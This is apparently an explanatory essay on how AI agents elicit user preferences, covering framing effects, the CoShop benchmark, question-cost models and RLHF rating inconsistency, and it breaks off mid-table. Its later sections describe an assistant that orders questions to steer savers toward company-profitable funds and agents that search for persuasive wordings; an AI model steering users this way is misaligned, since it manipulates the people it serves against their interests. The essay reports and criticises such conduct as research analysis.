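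Lasting answers can also be misleading. If the agent has already bought the fund, Ben may want to keep it because he owns it, just as students wanted more money for mugs they owned. An answer can also last because the person is always asked under the same conditions. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose snacks for the following week, and more of them picked unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Someone who asked them every afternoon might have found a stable preference for unhealthy snacks that depended on their being hungry.

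Rewording the question tests Ben's answer more directly. If the agent repeats the true odds and compares both options with today's balance, Anna still chooses the fund and Ben goes back to the account. Of the four, this comes closest to Bernheim and Rangel's method.

But it can only detect differences between the wordings the agent tries, and Ben might repeat his earlier answer to seem consistent. It also can't detect a false fact. Suppose the agent had wrongly told Ben that the chance of a loss was 2%. Compared with today's balance, the fund would be worth 1,960 − 60 × 5 = £1,660 to him, so he'd choose it over the account under both the original wording and the shortfall wording. His answer would pass despite being wrong. An informed person can also fail if they misread a new wording.

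The last test is whether the person keeps their answer after hearing the best case for the other option. The agent might tell Ben that in a bad year, he would end up £3,600 worse off than with the account. If he switches back, the agent learns that his answer depends on which case he heard last. Anna is more likely to stay with the fund, because at the true odds she prefers it by a comfortable margin.

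However, someone who ignores every argument passes this test without understanding anything, and an agreeable person may fail it even when their first reason was good. The result also depends on the quality of the arguments. Many volunteers in the German experiment on Allais's problem switched after reading a single argument, but an answer isn't bad just because people can be talked out of it. The agent also has to judge which opposing explanation is best, and it may be bad at arguing against its own recommendation.

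The tests miss different problems, so they are more useful together. Rewording would show that Ben relied on the remark, and checking the fund's published figures would reveal that the 2% was false. Someone who is stubborn, or badly informed about something the agent never mentioned, could still give an answer that passes every test.

If Ben's answers keep changing with the wording, the agent can tell him so and let him decide which one counts. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that people can choose how much authority to give to what a hypothetical version of themselves would want, and that they partly create themselves by doing so. Ben might decide he cares more about missing out than about losing money, or that he'd rather sleep well.

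If he asks for the fund now, knowing the odds, the agent can buy it, since it's his money. But his request doesn't justify recording him as comfortable with risk, because with the shortfall in mind he'd choose the fund no matter how heavily he weighed losses.

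## When must an AI agent explain before it asks?

Anna and Ben each had an answer before the agent explained anything, but many users don't have one. A first-time investor may not know what it means for a fund to hedge its foreign currency, and rewording the question won't give them a preference about it. An agent that can send only a few messages has to decide when to ask immediately and when to explain first.

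### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues modeled this problem in CoPref, where a user shops for an item with many features. Boots, for example, differ in price, width and depth of tread. The user's *preference state* is the list of features on which they have formed a preference. It starts short and grows during the conversation. At the end, the user judges the agent's recommendations only by the features on the list, so someone who never learned that boots come in different widths can't reliably pick the pair that fits.

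Features fall into three types, depending on what the user needs before they can form a preference. The savings examples here are invented:

| Type | Shopping example | Savings example | What adds it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | price | when they'll need the money | a question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | a slogan on a shirt | how much a fund goes up and down | an example |
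| Credence | viscose or lyocell fabric | currency hedging | an explanation |

Asking a beginner about currency hedging achieves nothing. Showing them a hedged fund and an unhedged one doesn't help either, because they can't tell what the difference would mean for them.

The three types come from economics, where they describe how buyers judge a product. Darby and Karni wrote about credence qualities in a 1973 paper on fraud. These qualities are relevant to fraud because a buyer who can't check an expert's claims has to take them on trust. Economists usually assign each feature to one type for all buyers, but in CoPref the type depends on the person. For a currency trader, for example, hedging is a search feature.

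Most earlier tests of question-asking agents used simulated users who could answer any question about their preferences. The best strategy with such a user is to ask as many questions as possible, which would annoy a real user.

### Twenty-five people and a sweater

To test the model, Saracay and colleagues recruited 25 people by word of mouth, most of them probably under 30. The participants imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as material and neckline. For each feature, they could state a preference, ask for examples, ask for an explanation, or say they didn't care. Those who asked for help received it and then answered again.

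Examples led to a stated preference in 85% of cases, and explanations did in 75%. Of the 25 participants, 44% asked for examples of some features and explanations of others. Apart from gender, no feature belonged to the same type for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of things to explain. But requests for explanations clustered around a few technical features, such as shoulder style.

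The two percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Any non-empty written answer counted as a preference, so "wool, I suppose" counted as much as a considered view. "I don't care" counted as a settled preference if someone chose it straight away but as a failure if they chose it after an explanation. Yet someone who learns what a raglan sleeve is and decides that it doesn't matter has given an informed answer. Nobody was asked the same question twice without help, so we don't know how many people would have come up with an answer anyway.

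A more serious problem for a savings agent is that the method finds only the gaps in knowledge that people notice. A saver who is wrong about the fund's chance of a loss would answer at once, so the study would classify that chance as a search feature, which needs no explanation.

### Agents that rarely explain

CoShop is a benchmark in which agents help simulated CoPref users shop for clothes, films and books. Each category has 100 users, and each user has a target item taken from a real person's purchases or ratings. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue, and recommends five items. The user then picks one, and the agent and user succeed if it is the target.

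The language model that plays the user sees only the current preference state, so it can't reveal a preference that the user hasn't formed yet. Each user begins with slightly too little information for a model to find the target. This is how often the user picked the right item, with averages worked out from the published results:

| Agent | Clothes | Films | Books | Average | Preferences formed by the end, average |
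|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 28% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 19% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 16% | 23% |

No agent scored above 56% in any category. Weak searching can't explain the stronger agents' low scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received the user's full preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time after a conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with users who could answer every question, and 27.7% when some features needed an example or an explanation.

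GPT-4.1 mini had the best average accuracy, although it was one of the smaller models. It typically used all five turns, while GPT-5.2 stopped after two turns in 37% of conversations and started searching with a poor idea of what the user wanted. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. Access to the user's earlier ratings didn't help either of the models tested with it, and GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy fell from 36% to 24%.

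The median number of explanations was zero for all five agents, even though their instructions summarised the theory of the three feature types. The benchmark's results suggest that this was not the main reason for the low scores. Credence features make up about a quarter of the relevant features for clothes, 10% for films and 15% for books. An agent that never explained could therefore still have helped users form most of their preferences, but even the best agents left 46% of them unformed for clothes and about 60% for films and books. A question or a good example could have helped users form most of the missing preferences.

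The agents showed examples but often described them by repeating what the user had already asked for. Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with automatic ones that listed every feature in the catalogue. With this change, users of GPT-4.1 mini formed 61% of their preferences, up from 44%, and the model's accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

That gain probably overstates how much fuller descriptions would help people. A simulated user takes in every feature the agent lists, and a typical piece of clothing has about 37. Few people would want to read that many for each of ten sweaters.

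The benchmark is also better evidence about how agents behave than about which features need explaining. The researchers inferred each feature's type from purchase histories. They labelled a feature a search feature if the user bought items with it unusually often, and a credence feature if the user bought such items unusually rarely or the feature was rare in the catalogue. This rule makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 book buyers, though few people need a technical explanation to understand it.

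One result supports explaining things to users instead of only extracting their preferences. When the researchers gave users complete descriptions of the recommended items and a full preference state, the users picked the target more often than the agent ranked it first, and this held for all five agents. It is therefore useful for users to be well informed when they choose an item at the end of the process, as well as at the beginning.

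### A user who can't be misled

A CoPref user has a fixed target item, so an explanation can reveal a preference but never distort it. If the target is a wool sweater, the user will say "wool" whether the agent gives a fair comparison of wool and acrylic or a sales pitch for acrylic.

This model can't represent someone like Ben, because a simulated Ben would start with either the fund or the savings account as his target, and the remark about the £1,400 shortfall couldn't change it.

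An agent that learned from such users would have a reason to explain more, but not to explain fairly. This matters most for credence features, because the users who need an explanation can't judge whether it is a good one. CoPref includes the buyer's dependence on the expert but leaves out fraud by the expert, which is what made economists interested in that dependence.

Saracay and colleagues acknowledge two other simplifications: one suitable message is always enough to form a preference, and the user never forgets or revises it. They point out that this makes the simulated users easier to help than real ones, which makes the agents' low scores more striking. That seems right, but because the simulated preferences never change once formed, an agent could score 100% on CoShop and still talk half of its real customers into the wrong fund.

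A harder version of the benchmark could include users whose answers depend partly on how the agent explains a feature. Agents would lose points if two accurate explanations led to different purchases. To make such users realistic, researchers would need to know how much real people's answers change when they can talk to an AI first.

### A chat window beside the question

In *The What, When and Why of AI Use in Online Preference Elicitation*, Brooksby and Morozova (2025) registered a trial that gives some respondents this opportunity. They planned to recruit 128 people online for tasks about risk and give a random half of them a chat window with a language model next to the tasks. Other groups would do tasks about patience or about sharing and trust.

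Each person in the risk group does two kinds of task, six times each. In one, they divide money between a safe option and a risky investment. In the other, they name the lowest price they'd accept for a gamble, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the computer's price is at least as high as theirs, they sell the gamble at the computer's price. Otherwise, they play the gamble. The best strategy is to name what the gamble is worth to them, but many people find this hard to see, so an explanation could help.

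The researchers will compare the two halves on their investments and certainty equivalents. They will also record the chats and ask people how intuitive each task was and how much they would pay to have the AI decide for them.

The trial was due to run from 14 October to 16 December 2025, and its registry entry lists no data or paper. The entry's abstract describes effects of the chat window as if they were findings, but it isn't evidence of what the trial found, because the entry dates from the day before the planned start.

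With 64 people in each half, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 standard deviations or more, which is close to the average size of the framing effect in problems like the one about the disease. If only half of the people with a chat window use it, the effect on those who do would have to be twice as large for the trial to detect it.

Suppose the trial finds a difference in one of its planned measures, how far people's prices are from the gamble's average payout. Someone who would sell a 50% chance of $10 for $4 might ask the chatbot, read that the gamble is worth $5 on average, and type in 5. They may have understood the task better, or they may just have copied the number. An agent that saw only the price would conclude that they don't mind risk. The chat records could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the person asked "how does this task work?"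 or "what should I put?"

### What a question costs

Users have limited patience, so agents can't ask about everything, let alone explain everything. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, describe the trade-off with a simple formula for how well an agent serves its user:

utility = *n* − *k* − *B*

Here *n* is the number of yes/no preferences that matter for the task, *k* is the number the agent asks about, and *B* is the number of remaining preferences that it guesses wrong. A question carries the same penalty as a wrong guess. Because learning one preference prevents at most one wrong guess about that preference, a question is worth asking only if the answer also improves the agent's other guesses.

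It can do that because preferences are correlated. In the model, everyone belongs to one of two groups, one that starts with "yes" for every preference and one that starts with "no". Each preference then flips with probability *p*.

Suppose a savings agent needs to know four preferences: whether the user would risk a loss, lock up their money for a year, hold foreign shares, and invest in small companies. Half of users are adventurous and start with four yeses, half are cautious and start with four noes, and *p* is 10%. If the agent asks nothing, it gets two of the four wrong on average, so the utility is 4 − 0 − 2 = 2.

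Now suppose it asks about the chance of a loss. Another preference matches the answer if neither of them has flipped or if both have, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. The agent gets 18% of its three remaining guesses wrong, or 0.54 on average, and the utility is 4 − 1 − 0.54 = 2.46. The question was worth asking. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Questions asked | Utility if 10% of preferences flip | Utility if 30% of preferences flip |
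|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

A second question doesn't improve the remaining guesses. If the two answers agree, the agent is more confident, but if they disagree, it has to guess at random, and on average the gain and the loss are equal. When preferences flip more than about 21% of the time, one answer predicts the others so poorly that the agent should ask nothing.

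The agent should also ask nothing if it already has a good idea of who the user is. Suppose that 90% of users are adventurous and *p* is 10% again. Guessing "yes" every time gives an average utility of 3.28, which no question can improve on, but an adventurous user gets 3.6 correct guesses out of four while a cautious user gets only 0.4. Park and colleagues are particularly concerned that the best policy on average can serve a minority very badly.

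They also tested the idea on the sushi preferences of 5,000 people, using a lower penalty of 0.3 wrong guesses per question. Asking about four of the ten kinds of sushi was best on average for predicting which ones a person ranked in their top two. When the researchers gave much more weight to the people whom the guesses served worst, asking about nine or all ten became best. An agent acting for one person should probably lean toward asking more, because being right about most savers doesn't help a saver it has misunderstood.

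The model assumes that people can answer every question, but it's easy to extend it to include an explanation. In the four-preference example, one answer reduces the expected number of wrong guesses by 1.46, from 2 to 0.54. The question itself is as much of a burden on the user as one wrong guess, so it's still worth asking if the time and effort the explanation takes are less of a burden than 0.46 of a wrong guess. If only 75% of people can answer after the explanation, as with the sweaters, the average reduction falls to about 1.10. That leaves only about 0.10 for the explanation, so it has to be very quick.

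With 20 preferences instead of four, one answer prevents 6.58 wrong guesses, which makes even a long explanation worthwhile. So an agent should explain first when it can learn a lot about the user's other preferences from the answer. If the answer would settle only one small matter, the agent may do better to guess and let the user correct it.

Steering can make a question not worth asking. Suppose the user has a true preference, but the explanation reverses one answer in five at random. The agent is then wrong 20% of the time about the preference it asked about, and 31% of the time about each of the others. In the four-preference case, the question prevents only 0.88 wrong guesses, which is too few to justify asking instead of guessing, even if the explanation takes no time.

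### When the user doesn't know

Some current systems skip the explanation and treat users who don't know an answer as if they didn't care. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to ask people about films, starting with broad questions about genre and moving on to details such as directors. In the tests, a simulated user answers from a written profile and says "I don't know" if the profile doesn't cover the question, which the system records as "No Preference".

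This does no harm in the simulation, where the profile contains everything the user cares about. But a real person who has never heard of film noir might love it. The system keeps a list of its past questions to avoid repeating them, so it might never ask that person about film noir again.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system that asks users how they like things explained. Users rate features such as humour or formal definitions from 1 to 5, and "no preference" counts as neutral. CAPE uses patterns in other people's preferences to infer a user's remaining preferences. If someone gives a conversational tone the lowest rating, for example, it asks about formal definitions next.

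This works well in simulation. On a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, CAPE averaged 81 after five questions. But if a user picks "no preference" only because they don't know what a formal definition is, CAPE will use the same patterns to change its guesses about several things they do understand. Bose and colleagues say that CAPE doesn't help users form preferences they haven't yet considered.

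In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) describe the system closest to the savings agent. GUIDE recommends investment portfolios. It can ask users to compare two portfolios, say which of two aims matters more, or set firm rules such as a limit on risk, and it can interpret free-text replies. Comparing portfolios may help people who need examples, but none of its question types provides an explanation. When a user has said little, GUIDE relies partly on survey data about similar investors.

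Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five invented investors with fixed, hidden preferences who, like the shoppers in CoShop, could not be misled. The gap between its recommendation and the best available portfolio fell from 0.278 after one turn to 0.038 after five, on a scale where zero is perfect. It then rose to 0.081 by the fifteenth turn, so the extra questions made the recommendations somewhat worse even for users who always knew what they wanted.

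When someone doesn't know enough to have a preference, it is better for the agent to use the average of similar people than to record indifference, provided it treats the average as a guess that it can drop later. The form in the sweater study has an even simpler solution, which is to offer "I don't care" and "I'm not sure" as separate answers. If a saver says they don't care about currency hedging, the agent can record that and move on. If they say they aren't sure, it should either explain hedging or choose a sensible default and tell them it has.

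## How does the agent's framing enter the type it infers?

After a user answers, the agent has to estimate the user's tastes from the answer. The simplest way is to assume that the answer equals the true taste plus random error. If the agent's wording also pushed the answer in one direction, the agent will count that push as part of the user's type.

### Asking more questions in the same words

Suppose risk tolerance runs from 0 to 100. Across all users it averages 50, with a variance of 100. Each answer a user gives is

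answer = *T* + *b* + noise

where *T* is the user's true tolerance, *b* is the number of points by which the wording shifts the answer, and the noise averages zero with a variance of 100. The agent assumes that *b* is zero.

After *n* answers, the agent's best estimate is a weighted average of 50, its guess for a stranger, and the user's average answer. The weight on the user's answers is 100*n* / (100*n* + 100), or *n* / (*n* + 1). The wording adds *b* to the average answer, so it adds *bn* / (*n* + 1) to the estimate. The agent's uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation of *T* given the answers, is √(100 / (*n* + 1)). This doesn't depend on *b*, because the agent's model doesn't include *b*.

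Here is what happens if *b* is 8. (The 8 is invented, and only experiments can show how large real shifts are.)

| Answers | Expected error | Agent's standard deviation | Typical size of the actual error (root mean square) | How often the agent's 95% range contains *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 91% |
| 4 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 70% |
| 9 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 38% |
| 99 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 8.0 | almost never |

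With one answer, the agent still relies heavily on the population average, which limits how far its framing can shift the estimate. With nine, it relies almost entirely on what the user said, so the estimate includes nearly all of the shift. The extra questions reduce noise but add bias at about the same rate, so after nine answers the agent is no more accurate than it was after four, but much more confident in a wrong value.

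If the shift varied at random from question to question, it would act like extra noise and mostly average out. A shift that the agent repeats, for example by always mentioning the possible gain first, biases the inferred type.

The population average may not reduce the framing's effect on the estimate at all. If the company calculated that average from earlier users who heard the same wording, the average will be 58 instead of 50, and the expected error will be the full 8 points from the first answer onward.

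An agent that allowed for an unknown shift would be less confident. Suppose it assumed that *b* averages zero across possible wordings, with a standard deviation of 8. Its uncertainty about *T* would then be 7.9 points after one answer and 6.5 after nine, and it would never fall below 6.2 however many questions it asked in that wording.

### What a second wording adds

Now suppose the agent asks the same user many questions in each of two wordings. The answers average 58 when it stresses gains and 46 when it stresses losses. Each average is *T* plus that wording's shift, so subtracting one from the other removes *T* and leaves a difference of 12 points between the shifts. All of these possibilities fit the answers:

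| Shift from the gain wording | Shift from the loss wording | True tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| +12 | 0 | 46 |
| +6 | −6 | 52 |
| 0 | −12 | 58 |
| +20 | +8 | 38 |

The agent could take the midpoint, 52, but that assumes the two wordings shift answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. Tolerances near 38 are rarer than tolerances near 52, so the rows aren't equally likely. But collecting more answers with the same two wordings won't show which wording is neutral, or whether either is.

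Companies face the same problem when they train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which uses people's ratings or comparisons of a model's behaviour to teach it what they want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that a single rating can't show whether it reflects a preference or the way somebody asked. They looked for annotators who had rated how harmful it would be to answer two differently worded versions of the same request. In an existing dataset with a scale of 0–100, they found three such pairs, with 90 to 100 annotators each:

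| Request | Average ratings of the two versions | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The reactor pair has a shared shift of about 15 points, like the *b* in the calculation. The app pair has almost no shared shift, but more than a fifth of annotators changed their answers by over 30 points, some up and some down. An agent that corrected everyone's answers by the average effect of the wording would not remove these individual shifts.

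Some of those large differences are probably noise, though. In another dataset, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers also decided for themselves which requests were equivalent, and others could reasonably disagree.

They also ran their own survey, in which 15 people rated two pairs of equivalent requests. The average rating changed by 17.7 points, and the change was statistically significant for one of the pairs. But only two participants (about 13%) changed their ratings by 15 points or more on either pair. These figures are hard to reconcile, because two people can hardly shift the average that far unless most of the others also moved by nearly 15 points. The survey is some evidence that wording matters, but it isn't useful for estimating *b*.

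Consistent answers don't rule out a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable ratings of the wrong thing. Similarly, a saver who always takes "risk" to mean "the chance of losing everything" will consistently sound cautious.

### A £10 difference

Suppose an agent offers a user an even chance of £100 or nothing and asks what guaranteed amount would be just as good. If the agent describes the gamble as "half the time you win £100", the user might say £40. If it says "half the time you walk away with nothing", the same user might say £30.

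Economists often summarise such answers by *constant relative risk aversion*, a single number *γ* that is zero for someone who goes by the average and higher for more cautious people. In this model, a sum of *x* pounds is worth *x*^(1 − *γ*) to the user when *γ* is below 1. If *C* is the certainty equivalent, then

*C*^(1 − *γ*) = ½ × 100^(1 − *γ*), so *γ* = 1 − ln(0.5) / ln(*C*/100).

An answer of £40 gives a *γ* of 0.24, and £30 gives 0.42.

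The agent might then use a rule from the economist Robert Merton to decide how much of the user's savings to hold in shares:

share = (extra expected return on shares) / (*γ* × variance of their returns)

The recommended share is inversely proportional to *γ*, so the one phrase that raises *γ* from 0.24 to 0.42 reduces that share by about 43%.

However, if shares return 4 percentage points a year more than a savings account, with a standard deviation of 18%, the rule recommends holding 507% of the user's savings in shares in the first case and 291% in the second. Both would require borrowing. An agent that caps the holding at 100% would recommend the same portfolio under either wording.

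The cap won't help with a question closer to the real decision. Suppose the agent asks about an even chance of a £50,000 or a £100,000 pension pot. A certainty equivalent of £66,700 implies a *γ* of 2 and a portfolio with 62% in shares, while £63,200 implies a *γ* of 3 and 41% in shares. An answer 5% lower would therefore move about £10,000 of a £50,000 portfolio out of shares.

### When wording changes what people believe

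These calculations add the shift to the answer without explaining where it comes from. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models framing as a change in what people believe before they see any evidence. A sender first chooses a framing, such as an advertising slogan, which gives the receiver a starting belief. The sender then provides evidence, and the receiver updates that belief correctly.

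The paper uses the example of a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. (The paper's wording swaps the two groups, but its figures fit only this version.) If the judge initially sees a 33% chance of guilt, a recommendation to convict raises it to 49.6%, and the judge acquits. If the prosecutor's style of argument nudges the starting belief to 33⅓%, the same recommendation raises it to exactly 50%, and the judge convicts. The prosecutor's chance of a conviction therefore rises from zero to about two-thirds.

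Something similar can happen with the choice between the £2,000/£3,000 fund and the £600 account. Suppose the agent states the true 10% chance of a loss, but its gloomy wording leads the user to act as if the chance were higher:

| Chance of a loss the user acts on | Loss weight *w* that would produce a refusal |
|---|---|
| 10% | above 4 |
| 12% | above 3.2 |
| 15% | above 2.4 |
| 20% | above 1.7 |

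The agent will use the top row. If the wording raises the chance to only 12%, it changes the answers of people whose *w* is between 3.2 and 4. The agent then concludes that their *w* is above 4, which is only slightly wrong, but all of the money goes into the account instead of the fund. The error is larger if the agent records users only as "cautious" or "comfortable with risk", because a tiny change in belief can then move someone from one category to the other.

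The agent can at least ask about a shift in belief. But people can accept the stated odds and still respond to the wording, as Ben did when he heard that the account would leave him £1,400 short. Dütting and colleagues' model leaves out such effects.

They also tested whether language models can predict the beliefs that a framing produces. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and 55 people the slogan and description of a real line of outdoor clothing, and asked how a style-conscious customer would see the products. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the people's, and Claude ranked the four possible product types in the same order as the people did. The test was limited because it used a single framing and the participants were guessing what somebody else would believe.

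The researchers then had the models repeatedly rewrite the slogan to increase the seller's predicted payoff. If such predictions are accurate enough, the maker of a savings agent could search for the most persuasive wording in the same way, without testing it on customers.

### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

An agent's estimate can be wrong because people don't answer the way the agent assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to bring people's answers closer to the assumption instead of changing the assumption.

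Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle lost points for moving and earned many for reaching the destination. The researchers taught everyone the scoring, then tested whether a learning program could infer it from the participants' choices. The program needs a *preference model*, an assumption about how people turn their goals into choices. Under the *partial return* model, people prefer the path that earned more points. Under the *regret* model, they prefer the path whose moves came closer to the best ones available. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may have been a bad decision either way.

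The researchers tried three interventions: showing people the relevant figure for each path, training them to use one of the rules, and changing only the question. In the third, the control group read "Which path do you prefer?" Others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret.

| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Did answers move towards the target? | Did the program learn a better scoring rule? |
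|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figures | Partial return | 39 / 42 | yes | yes |
| Show the figures | Regret | 43 / 42 | yes | yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | yes | no, worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | yes | yes |
| Train in one game, test in another | Partial return | 10 / 10 | yes | yes |
| Train in one game, test in another | Regret | 10 / 10 | no | yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | yes, slightly | yes |
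| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | not significantly | yes |
| Change the question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | not significantly | yes |
| Change the question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | not significantly | mixed |

The last two rows come from a game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. *Change in expected return* counts the points earned on a path plus how promising the vehicle's final position is. To encourage people to answer according to this measure, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question moved people's answers significantly, but towards the regret model rather than the intended one.

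Most of these groups were tiny. Each person gave dozens of answers, and the statistical tests compared answers rather than people, so the results may look stronger than nine or ten people can support. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training in the regret rule didn't carry over because learning the rule and then a new game tired people out.

Everyone in the experiment knew the scoring and had the same goal, so differences between the groups' answers came from the interventions and not from different tastes. Steering people's answers also usually helped the program, because it made them fit the program's assumption better.

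The same steering would do harm if the assumption didn't match the question. Suppose a savings agent shows a user that the fund gained £2,000 last year while the account paid £600, and asks which had the better outcome. Even a very cautious person will say the fund. An agent that takes this to mean the fund was the better *decision* will conclude that the user likes risk.

Training savers to answer in a particular way would be harder to justify than training players of a game. Nobody has told the savers what their goals are, so the agent can't check whether the training changed only how they answer or also what they want.

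### When the guess chooses the next explanation

An agent that adapts to its user may also choose its framing based on its current estimate of them. Suppose the savings agent asks its first question neutrally. After that, it presents the losses first if its estimate is below 50, which lowers answers by 8 points, and the gains first if its estimate is above 50, which raises them by 8 points.

Carla and Dan both have a true tolerance of 50, but noise makes Carla's first answer 44 and Dan's 56. If the noise in their next eight answers averages out, this is what follows:

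| | First answer | Estimate after one answer | Average of the next eight answers | Estimate after nine answers | Estimate if every explanation had been neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 44 | 47 | 42 | 43 | 49.4 |
| Dan | 56 | 53 | 58 | 57 | 50.6 |

Two people with identical tastes end up 14 points apart, though the agent puts its uncertainty about each at 3.2 points. Their later answers seem to confirm its first impression of each person. The agent never said anything false, and it may have had a good reason for its choices, since cautious people often want to hear about losses first.

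With these numbers, the agent's estimate can get stuck on either side of 50 for anyone with a true tolerance between 42 and 58, which is about 58% of users. For example, someone at 54 who hears the losses first will answer 46 on average, so the agent keeps classifying them as cautious. Someone at 60 will answer 52 on average, which eventually brings the estimate above 50. The agent then presents the gains first, the answers rise to about 68, and it overestimates the person's tolerance.

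*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an assistant interprets what a user says, tailors its explanations and questions to that interpretation, and then learns from the user's next request. Stored notes about the user are enough for this to happen, even if the company doesn't retrain the model. An assistant that helps with several parts of someone's life can also carry a guess from one to another, so a nervous answer about shares might lead to timid advice about changing jobs. The paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often feedback corrects or amplifies a wrong guess.

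Some existing systems have part of this loop. GUIDE, the portfolio adviser from Tiwari and colleagues, uses its current estimate of the investor to pick the next question. This is an efficient way to learn about the investor as long as the question doesn't also push the answer towards the estimate.

An agent can also keep returning to its first impression, as GPT-5.2 did when it asked shoppers to confirm what they had already said. In one conversation that Saracay and colleagues chose as an illustration, 14 of its 20 questions asked for such confirmation or asked how flexible the user was. An agent that mostly asks such questions gives the user few chances to bring up something that doesn't fit its first impression.

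### When the agent benefits from the order

The loop can arise without bad intentions, but *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) considers an assistant that has its own interests. The user starts out knowing nothing about the options. Each question, such as "this fund or something else?", divides the options into groups. The user learns the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average, and the questions continue until only one option is left.

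Here is an invented example with four funds. The last column shows how often the assistant would propose each fund first if it followed the paper's best policy:

| Fund | Value to the user | Value to the company | Chance of being proposed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own fund | 6 | 10 | 37% |
| Currency fund | 0 | 8 | 35% |
| Bond fund | 4 | 5 | 29% |
| Index fund | 10 | 1 | 0% |

If the assistant asks, "Do you want our own fund, or something else?", the user compares 6 with the average of the other three, about 4.7, and takes the company's fund. If it asks a user with the same tastes, "Do you want the index fund, or something else?", the user compares 10 with about 3.3 and takes the index fund.

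In this model, steering can never leave users with an option that is worth less to them than the average of all the options. That average is 5 here, so no sequence of questions could steer this user to the currency fund or the bond fund.

The assistant has information on what each fund is worth to the company but not on what it's worth to the user. If it always proposes the funds in the same order, it will do very badly with some users. Banchio and colleagues show that randomising the order guarantees, on average, at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what the assistant could have earned with full information about the user's tastes, where *n* is the number of options. The guarantee is a third for any four funds and 43% for the values in the table.

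The assistant randomises the order of the funds in a way that serves its private objective. It favours the funds that earn the company the most and never starts with the index fund, which is the best one for the user. If the assistant follows this policy to the end of the conversation, the user gets the company's own fund about 51% of the time and the index fund about 49%. An agent that treated the final choice as evidence of taste would record two different types for the same person.

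The user would have little reason to object. In this model, people always pick the best available group given what they can see, so they never wish they had picked a different one earlier in the conversation.

Writing for Bocconi University, where he works, Banchio compares a predictable assistant to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some diners are persuaded, and others ignore the waiter and choose for themselves. He concludes that demanding full transparency has a drawback, because an assistant that everyone can predict is less effective. But "effective" here means advancing the assistant's own interests. A diner who knows the waiter's habit can allow for it, which seems like a good reason to want transparency when the assistant's interests differ from the user's.

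The mathematics would be the same if the assistant had a benign objective, such as safety or showing people a variety of views. Banchio and colleagues call the paper a theoretical exercise and don't recommend the policy. Real users often know something about the options beforehand and can ask their own questions.

In the model, users are better protected when they can leave. If they might go elsewhere, the assistant has to give every fund, including the least profitable one, some chance of appearing as a separate option. If they can't leave and don't know what the assistant is hiding, its best policy is to show them only the company's own fund.

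## How far do AI explanations move people's choices?

The assistant that randomises the order of its funds exists only in a mathematical model, and the 8-point shift in risk tolerance was made up. Several teams have measured how real people's choices change after they read an AI's explanation or talk to a chatbot. Some teams let the AI explain in its usual way, which is closest to what a well-meaning savings agent does. Others told it which option to favour. Those experiments probably exaggerate everyday influence, but they make its cause much clearer, because researchers can pick the favoured option at random and see whether people's choices follow.

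### Exam questions with AI notes

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, let the AI explain in its usual way. They recruited 162 people online who said they had medical training, and gave each of them about six multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Participants answered a question alone, read an analysis of it by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. This is what happened in the 939 trials (the last column and the averages for the two columns before it are worked out from the published figures):

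| Model | Model's own accuracy | People who changed their answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
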